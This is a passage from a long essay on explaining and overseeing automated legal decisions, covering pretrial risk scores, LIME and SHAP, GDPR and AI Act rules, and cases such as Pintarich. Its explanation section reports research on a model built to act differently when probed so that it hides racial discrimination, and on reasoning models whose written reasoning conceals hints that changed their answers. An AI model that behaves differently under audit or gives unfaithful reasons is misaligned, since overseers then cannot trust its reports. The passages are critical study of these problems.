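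A judge could check all this in a minute, but court staff may not score by hand. To avoid human error, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires them to use software. It also requires every report to list the answers on all nine factors next to the scores, so Garrick's judge can know both the method and the reason for his result. Four of the five points toward his missed-hearings score come from the two hearings he missed, and without them he would have scored 2.

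She knows much less about the data. Suppose Garrick had two cases listed before the same judge on the same morning, the licence case and a shoplifting charge that the prosecutor later dropped. He spent that morning in hospital with a broken wrist, and the court issued warrants. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires staff to count two missed hearings because there were two cases, even though one charge was dropped and he was in hospital. They would count the absence even if no record showed that the summons had reached him. His score would be 4 if they had counted the morning as one missed hearing, and 2 if they had excused it.

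These rules exist because the score predicts best when staff count things as the researchers did, and letting each clerk decide which excuses to believe would make scoring less consistent. Staff may tell the judge about the hospital, but if nobody does, she will see "two or more" on the report and think the man ignored the court twice.

The 5 refers to the risk of missing at least one hearing in circumstances where the court then issues a warrant or something similar. It doesn't measure flight specifically, because a defendant who oversleeps and one who leaves the country both count. It also doesn't mean a five-in-six chance. To turn the 5 into a probability, the judge needs local records, and these differ. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) covers 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico and reports that only half of the people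 with a score of 5 appeared in court as required. In Bernalillo County, in the same state, the counts in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County’s Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) imply that about 62% did.

The probability that a score stands for can also change while the defendants stay the same. In Bernalillo County, the overall rate of missed hearings rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 33.5% after it. Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was probably a 2022 state Supreme Court order that made extra status hearings mandatory, which gave people more hearings to miss. A judge who learned in 2019 what probability a score of 5 stood for would have had the wrong figure by 2023.

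The violence flag is even easier to misread. In the two districts, 87.3% of the people with a flag had no new violent offence on record before their cases ended, compared with 95.3% of those without one. People with a flag do have a higher risk as a group, but a judge would be wrong to take the flag to mean "probably violent".

The error rate for people like Garrick depends on who counts as being like him. In Bernalillo County, 358 people had his combination of a 5 and a 3, of whom 142 missed a hearing and 216 did not. Nobody has figures for 26-year-old roofers who were in hospital at the time. Figures by race exist in some places but not others. *Public safety assessment* (2020), a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that the link between the missed-hearing score and actual missed hearings varied with race, though not in a way that led to disparate impact. In Bernalillo County, the violence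 flag did little better than a coin toss for Black defendants. If we used it to tell a Black defendant who went on to a new violent offence from one who didn't, tossing a coin when both or neither had a flag, we would be right about 53% of the time. The margin of error includes 50% and overlaps with the results for other groups. In the 2025 study, race was missing from 64.6% of the records, so Severson and colleagues could not compare results by race.

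All these figures also leave out the people whom judges kept in jail until their cases ended, because nobody can observe whether they would have turned up for court. If judges detain the riskiest people at each score, each score will look safer in the records than it is.

Finally, the scores don't determine what to do with Garrick. Each area writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release, and the official guidance is that this table should never include detention. Bernalillo County's table would have recommended releasing Garrick with the second of four levels of monitoring. Until April 2023, the table's top category was called "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". The county then renamed it as the fourth level of monitoring, without changing how it supervised anyone. So a judge who jails Garrick because he scored 5 can't say that the PSA recommended it.

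Despite these gaps, a public points table lets other people find its faults. A defendant aged 22 or younger gets 2 points towards the new-arrest score. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson found practically no correlation between that factor and new offending, so the points had almost no basis there. In the two other districts, age ranked as the most important predictor of new offending, which suggests the problem is local. Their report also puts the violence flag at a score of 5 or 6, while the official table starts it at 4. Whichever is wrong, a defence lawyer can find the discrepancy and ask which rule the county's software follows.

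### What an opaque model leaves out

Suppose the county replaces the table with a machine-learned model that uses several hundred facts about each defendant. The judge could still learn how often people with a given score miss hearings, and staff could print the data with some effort. But she could no longer work out the score, and perhaps nobody could tell her why Garrick got it.

In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi trace the difficulty of understanding machine-learning models to three features. The models draw on more data than a person could consider in a lifetime, their techniques interact in complicated ways, and their conclusions are often counterintuitive. In an example they borrow, a program predicts what shoes people like from the fruit they buy for breakfast. The prediction may be accurate, but we wouldn't be able to make sense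 of it.

However, a model can be opaque even when its results are easy to check. If software matches a face to a passport photograph, an official can compare the two pictures. Sarid and Ben-Zvi therefore reserve the word "inscrutable" for algorithms whose predictions nobody can independently verify when they are made. Anyone with Ruth Amsel's payslips can check her debt by recalculating it. Nobody can check the prediction that Garrick will miss a hearing when it is made, and if the judge detains him, nobody will ever find out whether it was true.

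*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that a good error rate is sometimes enough. It distinguishes three ways to assess a tool. We can examine its inner workings, measure its accuracy over many cases, or change the inputs one at a time to see which facts made a difference. It holds that accuracy is enough when the tool predicts something other than what the person will do, provided the errors are fairly distributed. It gives the example of TrueAllele, a proprietary program that analyses mixed DNA samples. In a Pennsylvania murder case, the defendant objected that no outside scientist could examine the software. The court replied that scientists can test whether a program is reliable without seeing its source code, which seems right.

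According to the same chapter, predictions about what somebody will do are different because people should have a fair chance to avoid a burden by choosing well. The Opioid Risk Tool is a questionnaire that doctors use to predict whether patients will misuse painkillers. It counts a family history of drug abuse and, for women only, sexual abuse in childhood. Some doctors have refused or withdrawn treatment because of high scores. A doctor who knew how accurate the tool was, but not which facts produced a score, would never discover that she was denying a woman pain relief because the woman was abused as a child.

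The chapter concludes that a court should give such a prediction no weight unless it rests only on the person's own past actions, and the person could have known that those actions might have this result. The PSA doesn't clearly pass this demanding test. It counts being 22, which nobody chooses, and a pending charge, which is only an accusation. It also counts Garrick's absence as it would a deliberate one, although he did not choose to be in hospital. But we can argue about this only because we know what the PSA counts.

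So for a prediction like Garrick's, the judge needs the reason for the result. Without it, she can't tell whether the score counts something she has already considered, something untrue or something she should ignore. She also needs the error rate, because a reason can sound sensible and predict nothing, as age did in Bernalillo County. Neither is much use if she misreads the output or the data are wrong. She probably doesn't need to understand the method's mathematics, as long as experts who answer to the court have checked it and the reason she is given is the real one. An opaque model makes that last condition hard to meet.

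### Explanations made afterwards

The usual remedy is to run a second program that explains the first. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a model's output after the fact. Both use only the model's inputs and outputs, and both assume that the model can be queried any number of times.

A small invented model shows how they work. It predicts missed hearings from two facts: whether the defendant has missed one before and whether he has recently moved.

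| | Has not moved | Has moved |
|---|---|---|
| **No missed hearing** | 10% | 10% |
| **Missed hearing** | 20% | 50% |

Garrick has missed a hearing and, according to the records, has moved, so the model predicts 50%. Why does it predict 50% for him when it predicts 10% for someone with neither fact on file?

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. If we add the missed hearing first, the risk rises by 10 points, and the move then adds 30. If we add the move first, it changes nothing, and the missed hearing then adds 40. The missed hearing therefore gets 25 points, the average of 10 and 40, and the move gets 15, the average of 30 and 0. Together they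 account for the full 40-point rise from 10% to 50%.

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It creates many altered versions of Garrick's data, runs each through the model, and fits a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each fact. The fit gives more weight to the versions closest to his actual data. If LIME gives nearly all the weight to versions that differ from his data in a single fact, it attributes 40 points to the missed hearing and 30 to the move, because removing them one at a time would lower his risk by 40 and 30 points respectively. If it weights all four combinations of the two facts equally, it gets 25 and 15, the same as SHAP.

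So one method can give two accounts of the same prediction, depending on a setting that neither the judge nor Garrick is likely to hear about. Both accounts are correct answers to slightly different questions, and the difference can matter in court. Suppose the record is wrong and Garrick never moved. His lawyer, seeing 15 points next to the move, would expect the correction to lower Garrick's risk to 35%, but it would fall to 20%. The explanation leaves out the most important thing about the model, which is that moving house matters only in combination with a missed hearing.

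Real models use many more facts, with far more combinations, so programs usually estimate these numbers from samples. LIME may give a somewhat different answer each time someone runs it. SHAP's results also depend on the chosen comparison group, since a fact that sets Garrick apart from all adults may not set him apart from other people under arrest.

A dishonest vendor could also exploit these methods, because the altered versions often look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that detected such artificial cases and decided them by harmless facts, while deciding real cases by race. The explanations therefore pointed mostly to the harmless facts, and a court that relied on them could have approved a model that discriminated by race.

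The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that for serious decisions we should build models people can read rather than try to explain opaque ones. She points out that an after-the-fact explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, we could throw the model away and use the explanation. An explanation that is right for 90% of defendants is wrong for the other 10%, and nobody can tell which group Garrick is in.

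Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate than opaque ones where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record. One of her examples is a short list of rules that a computer derived from Florida court records. It predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On those records it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial program in the *Loomis* case. She adds that companies have little reason to look for such rules, because it is hard to charge for so short a formula.

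This argument seems strong for courts, where most of the data are of that kind. It is weaker for photographs or recordings, where no single pixel or sound sample means anything on its own. A readable model may still be a bad one. Rudin's rules count a defendant's sex, which many people would reject as a ground for detention, although they can at least see that it is counted and object. Experiments have to settle whether people spot more mistakes when a model is readable.

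### When the machine gives its own reasons

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave its answer, so no second program is needed to explain it. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system in which a language model is instructed to sort cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive", and to give specific reasons. These would be far more useful to a litigant than a list of percentages, provided they are the actual reasons for the result. Metikoš and van Domselaar call an explanation faithful, as opposed to merely plausible, if it reveals how the system actually worked.

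Researchers can test faithfulness by changing something in the question and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a judge should not take detail as a sign of honesty.

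The same thing could happen in Garrick's case. A police officer might write in the file that Garrick "looks like a runner", and that note could change the model's decision from release to detention. The model's explanation might then be two sensible paragraphs about missed hearings.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted hints, which could be criticized as artificial. The researchers asked pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and argued for each, which suggests that something other than the facts was driving the answers. By the paper's measure, this happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length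 first.

The two tests measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The second test catches only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so a model that was harsh on every roofer would pass it. The first covers only cases where something improper had already affected the answer, so it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use. Developers have also since released newer models, whose rates may differ. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on one test and badly on the other, so a good result on one kind of test is not enough to trust a model's reasons in court.

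This sort of evidence could answer Tasioulas's question of whether a legal reason really caused a decision. For now, a judge can assess whether a language model's stated reasons are good, but she can't assume they are why the model recommended jail. If she checks them against the file and the law and finds them convincing, she has her own grounds for the decision and has used the model as a source of arguments.

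### What the affected person needs

The affected person needs to understand enough to contest the result. For Garrick, that means seeing the answers on each factor, knowing that four of his five points come from a single morning, and having a chance to tell the judge where he was. He doesn't need to know how statisticians chose the points, but his lawyer might want to and should be able to ask.

Garrick can't find out alone whether the system treats people like him unfairly. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a customer a loan. She can't see why, and even a perfect explanation of her own case would not show whether the bank refuses an unusual number of women. The article also cites a 2016 finding by Angwin and colleagues that, among people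 who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to label black people higher risk as white people. Nobody could have learned this from one defendant's report. Public bodies or independent researchers therefore have to measure error rates across groups and publish them, so that people like Garrick can use the figures.

European law has begun to specify what explanation a person may demand of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. She had no legal right to the contract, but the EU's Court of Justice used her case to interpret the GDPR. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the court recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works, and held that the right's main purpose is to let people contest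 the result.

The court also ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, which of the person's data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

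If Amsel lived in the EU, a proper explanation might read: "We took your yearly pay and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If we had used what you earned in each fortnight, you would owe nothing." She could win her case with those two sentences, which take no technical skill to follow. The agency would almost certainly notice its mistake while writing them.

A weakness of these explanations, though, is that somebody has to choose which data to vary. An official could truthfully tell Garrick that he would have scored 4 instead of 5 without his earlier conviction, and still leave out the missed hearings, which matter more and which he has grounds to dispute. So it is safer to tell people all the important factors and let them choose what to contest.

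The GDPR limits this right, too, to solely automated decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that courts mostly use software to assist judges, not replace them, so the right rarely helps litigants. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act goes further by covering decisions that a person makes based on output from certain high-risk systems, including those that help judges research and interpret facts and law. Someone affected by such a decision may ask whoever used the system for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

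But the explanation has to cover the role of the system and "the main elements of the decision taken". An authority might argue that it met this requirement by saying that an official considered a risk score along with the person's record. That describes the decision but doesn't explain why the score was high. If courts accept such answers, Article 86 will give people less than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does, even though it covers many more cases. Article 86 would probably not help Amsel at all, because the Act doesn't treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, which is all her agency's averaging does.

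The affected person's understanding also depends on the reviewer's, as the Court of Justice recognised in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022). The case concerned an EU directive under which airlines give passenger data to the authorities, who screen it for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria and requires a person to review each match individually. The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention.

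It also objected to their opacity. If nobody can find out why a program matched a passenger, the passenger may have no effective way to challenge the match in court. Opacity weakens the review too. An official who knows that the system picked out a man because he paid cash for a one-way ticket can ask whether there is an innocent explanation. If she knows only that it picked him out, she can investigate him from scratch or accept the match without checking it.

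## What counts as taking a considered position on a machine's result?

An official can understand why a program matched a passenger and still approve the match without considering his case. The strong reading requires her to judge for herself that the result is right and to take responsibility for it. Courts had to work out what this involves long before officials used software, because officials were already tempted to let someone else decide.

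### Dictation and fettered discretion

Statutes often give an official discretion, a choice left to the official's own judgment. Under two old rules of the English courts, the official may not let somebody else dictate the decision, and may not "fetter" the discretion by resolving in advance to treat every case alike. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, applies both rules to software.

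The usual example of dictation is a 1970 case, *Lavender v Minister of Housing*. A company wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister's policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object, and he refused permission because the agriculture minister objected. The court set the refusal aside because the statute gave the decision to the housing minister, but the agriculture minister had in effect made it. The housing minister could take advice, but he had to decide for himself how much weight to give it.

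*British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, decided the same year, concerned fettering. A ministry gave grants for industrial equipment but had a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the ministry to keep its policy, provided it was always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

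Both rules were made for ministers and officials, but they fit Tom Garrick's judge well. If she follows the score of 8 without opening his file, the program has dictated her decision. If she has decided to detain everyone who scores 8 or more, whatever their lawyers tell her, she has fettered her discretion, even if she wrote that policy herself.

Sales thinks an official may lawfully use software for a discretionary decision if she can show that she exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. He would also have courts check whether she considered the relevance of the program's inputs, its accuracy in real use, any important factors it left out, and the uncertainty of the link between the inputs and the prediction. She could hardly consider these things if nobody had explained the program to her, so on his account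 taking a considered position requires a good deal of understanding.

Sales also raises the prior question of whether the authority may use the software at all. If a statute names the person who must decide, that person can't simply pass the job to somebody else. He warns against assuming that a power to delegate to a junior official includes a power to delegate to a program.

These rules protect only discretion, and many machine decisions involve none. Whether Ruth Amsel owes £2,990 depends on what she earned and when, not on anyone's choice. She complains that the agency used the wrong rule, and her complaint would be just as strong if an open-minded official had applied that rule by hand. Even where there is discretion, the law in *British Oxygen* did not require the ministry to think about every case. The ministry could send routine refusals as long as it listened to anyone with a new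 argument and was ready to think again.

### The letter that nobody read

Judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) over whether a result that nobody thought about is a decision.

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for A$1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. Celantano had legal authority to waive all of it, but an internal policy had led him to believe his limit was $75,000.

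The two men spoke by phone in early December. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he could pay by February, "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank. Celantano's note of the call records a different arrangement, in which Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Celantano then keyed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter, which he did not read. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a payout figure that included estimated interest. At the trial, Celantano could not explain how that sentence had got into the letter.

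Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him it was still considering the interest, and in May 2015 it demanded $344,604.90. A year later it agreed to waive part of that.

The case depended on whether the letter was a decision to waive the interest. Both sides accepted that if it was, the office had already used its power and could not use it again to leave Pintarich worse off. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that his payment would settle everything, but he lost by two to one.

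Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had sent the letter, but he had reached no conclusion about the interest, so he had not decided to waive it. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters. But they thought the circumstances were unusual and unlikely to arise often.

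Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken its test from a refugee case about when a tribunal's ruling became final, in which nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the matter. Kerr agreed that the test describes how decisions usually come about, but wrote that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already let software make decisions in bulk. He would have looked at whether Celantano was doing his ordinary job and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without checking for his typist's mistakes, nobody would deny that he had made a decision. Kerr also found it artificial for the office to stand by the payment date in the letter but disown what it said about interest. He pointed out that a bank had lent money in reliance on the letter.

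Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) calls the refusal a missed opportunity. She doubts that such cases will be rare, and cites a journalist's count of 29 provisions in federal legislation that expressly let computers make decisions for officials. Those provisions also show how easily a parliament can remove the majority's requirement of a mental process, by passing a statute that treats a computer's output as the agency's decision.

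The principle exists to stop people losing rights through results that nobody considered, and an authority can't use it as an excuse to go back on a promise because its own officer didn't read the letter. The majority seems to support the principle by insisting on a thinking human, but its ruling benefited the tax office.

The majority's test could even hurt Amsel. No official reached any conclusion about her, so her notice might not count as a decision, and the agency could argue in court that there is no decision for the judges to review. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue, so a court could probably avoid this result. Kerr's approach avoids it more simply, because it separates whether an authority made a decision from whether it made the decision properly. Amsel's notice looks like a decision, and the agency will collect the money as if it were one. She could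 therefore treat it as a decision and argue that it was a bad one because nobody had considered it.

The trial judge gave the best account of what considering a case involves. He held that to waive the interest, Celantano would have had to turn his attention to the request and the reasons for it, decide whether any of the grounds in the statute applied, and satisfy himself that he had the authority. This is close to a considered position, whereas the appeal judges' "mental process" might take only a moment.

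### How current law tests human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest *solely* on automated processing. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice read it as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the prohibition applies even if the affected person never invokes it. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on Shufa* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards. The third matters most for public authorities, because a parliament can pass such a law for its benefits agency.

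If a signature were enough to make a decision no longer "solely" automated, an organisation could avoid the prohibition by having someone sign it. Regulators have therefore tried to specify what the person must do. In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board as requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret the machine's recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it is applied.

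ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* gives the example of a factory that monitors each worker's output and uses the figures to set the pay for each shift. This decision is solely automated. It would not be if a manager with discretion to change the pay weighed up the figures before applying them. Presumably this would hold even if the manager, after really thinking about it, left every worker's pay unchanged.

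In *SCHUFA* (officially *OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), the CJEU looked at what usually happened after the machine produced its result. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to banks. The case began when a bank refused somebody credit because of a poor score. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* explains that the applicant then asked SCHUFA for information about how it had calculated the score, and for the deletion of data. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not the agency, made the decision.

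The court disagreed. A low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It held that when a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores, and the bank usually could not explain them.

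If a similar rule covered Garrick's court, and judges there detained nearly everyone who scored 8, the score would count as the decision no matter who signed the order. But a pattern of agreement is only evidence that people aren't judging cases for themselves. A conscientious loan officer might study a hundred people with terrible scores and refuse 97 of them, and her record would look much like that of a colleague who refused them all on sight.

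Since leaving the EU, the UK has replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define that phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

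The more important change concerns decisions in which nobody is meaningfully involved. The UK regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes it as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. The main remaining restriction covers decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Otherwise an organisation may let software decide if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Amsel's agency could therefore send her notice without anyone reading it, as long as an official looked at it if she complained. The strong reading forbids this, because she would owe the money before anyone had considered whether she should.

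Human review now has two roles, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and organisations may also have a duty to provide it under data protection law. A council could do well at one and badly at the other if, for example, it had an excellent complaints team but nobody who looked at cases before the decision letters went out.

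Two other parts of the Act require different levels of human involvement. The police may withhold the safeguards if, for example, applying them would damage an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. So a suspect who doesn't know about a decision gets a human review automatically, whereas Amsel has to ask for one. The intelligence services have a much easier test. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process gives a human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence them, even, it seems, if nobody uses it.

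The Act also lets a minister declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A good regulation could set a minimum standard for review, but a minister could also declare that a glance at a screen is enough. The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is meant to inform a statutory code of practice. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

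California's privacy agency has more specific rules for businesses that use software for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must generally tell people about the software beforehand, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules don't cover public authorities or courts, so they wouldn't help Amsel or Garrick.

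Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also allow these people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without looking for evidence against it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article generally requires anyone to think about a particular result before it takes effect.

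The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their face or another physical feature. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement comes closer to the strong reading than anything else in the Act, although the EU or a member state can waive it by law for policing and border control if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

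Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, courts and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Rule | What a person must do, or be able to do | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation and fettering | Decide for themselves and listen to anyone with something new to say | A court can set the decision aside |
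| *Pintarich* | Reach a conclusion by a mental process | There may be no decision at all |
| GDPR Article 22, with guidance | Weigh the result before it applies, with authority and competence to change it | The decision is prohibited unless an exception applies |
| *SCHUFA* | Avoid leaning so heavily on a score that it settles the matter | Calculating the score counts as the automated decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Be "meaningfully" involved | Usually lawful, with safeguards afterwards |
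| California's rules | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information, and have authority to change the decision | The business owes people notice, an explanation and often an opt-out |
| AI Act Article 14 | Be able to understand, interpret and override the system | The supplier has broken the law |

Most of these rules depend on whether a person *could* have changed the result, and some also depend on whether she looked at it properly. Of the seven, only *Pintarich* expressly requires someone to have reached a conclusion for there to be a decision. Suppose an official reads all of Amsel's payslips, thinks the debt is probably wrong, and lets the notice go out because she doesn't want an argument with her manager. She would count as involved under California's test, and might under the regulators' guidance too. But she hasn't taken a considered position, because she doesn't believe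 the result is right.

### Can a position be taken in advance?

Suppose a parliament passes a law that anyone who files a tax return late must pay £100. Software compares each filing date with the deadline and sends penalty notices that no official reads. A florist who files nine days late gets one. It seems excessive to require an official to consider her case.

A defender of the principle can say that the legislators have already done the pondering. They concluded that everybody who files late should pay £100, and she is somebody who filed late. Checking the date is all that remains. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on several conditions:

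- the rule itself settles the case, so the people who made it could work out what it would do;
- it depends on simple facts that the records get right;
- the software applies that rule and no other;
- somebody will listen to a person who claims to be an exception.

The last condition comes from *British Oxygen*. If the florist was in a coma for those nine days, somebody has to be able to cancel the penalty.

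Amsel's notice fails the third condition because no legislator had endorsed the yearly average. If parliament had enacted the averaging itself, the law would have been bad, but any member could have worked out by hand in five minutes what it would do to a hotel worker and objected before the vote.

Nobody can do this with a machine-learned model. Suppose the legislators vote to detain everyone to whom a certain model gives an 8. They have endorsed a way of scoring people without knowing who will get an 8. They can't read the model to find out that it adds 30 points for moving house after a missed hearing. If the company retrains it on new data next year, different people may get an 8, and the legislators won't have voted for that change either.

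Legislators do often pass laws without knowing how they will apply, though. When they allow a court to detain anyone who is "likely to flee," they take no position on Garrick, but a judge must later take one by deciding whether he is likely to flee. If the law gives that decision to the model instead, nobody has to take a position on him.

They could also test the model first on, say, ten thousand old cases, freeze it so that it can't change, and vote to accept its error rate. That would be much better than voting without testing it. But they would be endorsing only a rate of mistakes, and Garrick would want to know whether the model was wrong about him. Such a vote might satisfy Taylor's idea of public control without anyone taking a considered position on Garrick himself.

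Written points tables are an intermediate case. A legislature could read the Public Safety Assessment and vote to count two missed hearings as four points. It could even have foreseen that this would include people who missed hearings because they were in hospital. But it couldn't settle in advance whether Garrick will turn up next time, because that depends on facts about him that the table doesn't contain. Advance endorsement therefore works best for small, fixed losses that follow from simple facts, and poorly where the law requires a judgment about a person. Anyone persuaded by Susienka will also think it inadequate for losses as grave as jail, however clear the rule.

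### Signs that somebody has thought about the case

Outsiders can't directly observe whether someone has taken a considered position. A person who has weighed a case usually leaves signs of having done so, but an organisation that wants to look careful can fake all of them.

The easiest sign to measure is time. If Garrick's judge sat for three hours, she had an average of four and a half minutes for each of her forty cases, including the time it took people to walk in and out. That is strong evidence that she didn't think carefully about each one. A longer time would be only weak evidence of careful thought, because a reviewer can open a file, leave it for twelve minutes, and have the whole time logged as review.

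Authority is hard to judge because it has to exist in practice as well as on paper. Celantano had full power to waive Pintarich's interest but couldn't make use of it because he didn't know he had it. Other officials know they can overrule the software, but the consequences of doing so can deter them. For example, an agency can give every reviewer an override button and then require two managers' signatures each time somebody presses it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the UK regulator's view that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. An inspector could check this by comparing the effort and consequences of overriding with those of approving. If approving takes one click and overriding takes a two-page form, a policy that allows overrides is weak evidence that reviewers have authority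 in practice.

Reviewers also need the file, including whatever the software left out. Amsel's payslips would have exposed the mistake at once, but the agency could have shown its reviewer only a summary with Amsel's average income at the top. The reviewer could have studied that summary carefully without finding anything wrong. An agency could also fake access by linking to the payslips but giving reviewers no time to read them.

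Written reasons are better evidence when they mention something particular to the case, such as the hospital visit that explains Garrick's missed hearings. In *Doody*, a case about how long a prisoner must serve, the House of Lords wanted to see how the Home Secretary's mind was working. But staff can paste in standard paragraphs, and a language model can now write different reasons for every file, with the right names and dates. Reasons given only after a complaint are weaker evidence still. Sales notes that courts resist new justifications for old decisions, since even an honest official may reshape her reasons to answer the challenge, and he thinks the same caution should apply to software. As precautions, the reviewer could write down a provisional view before she sees the machine's result, and could be asked later, without her notes, what would have changed her mind.

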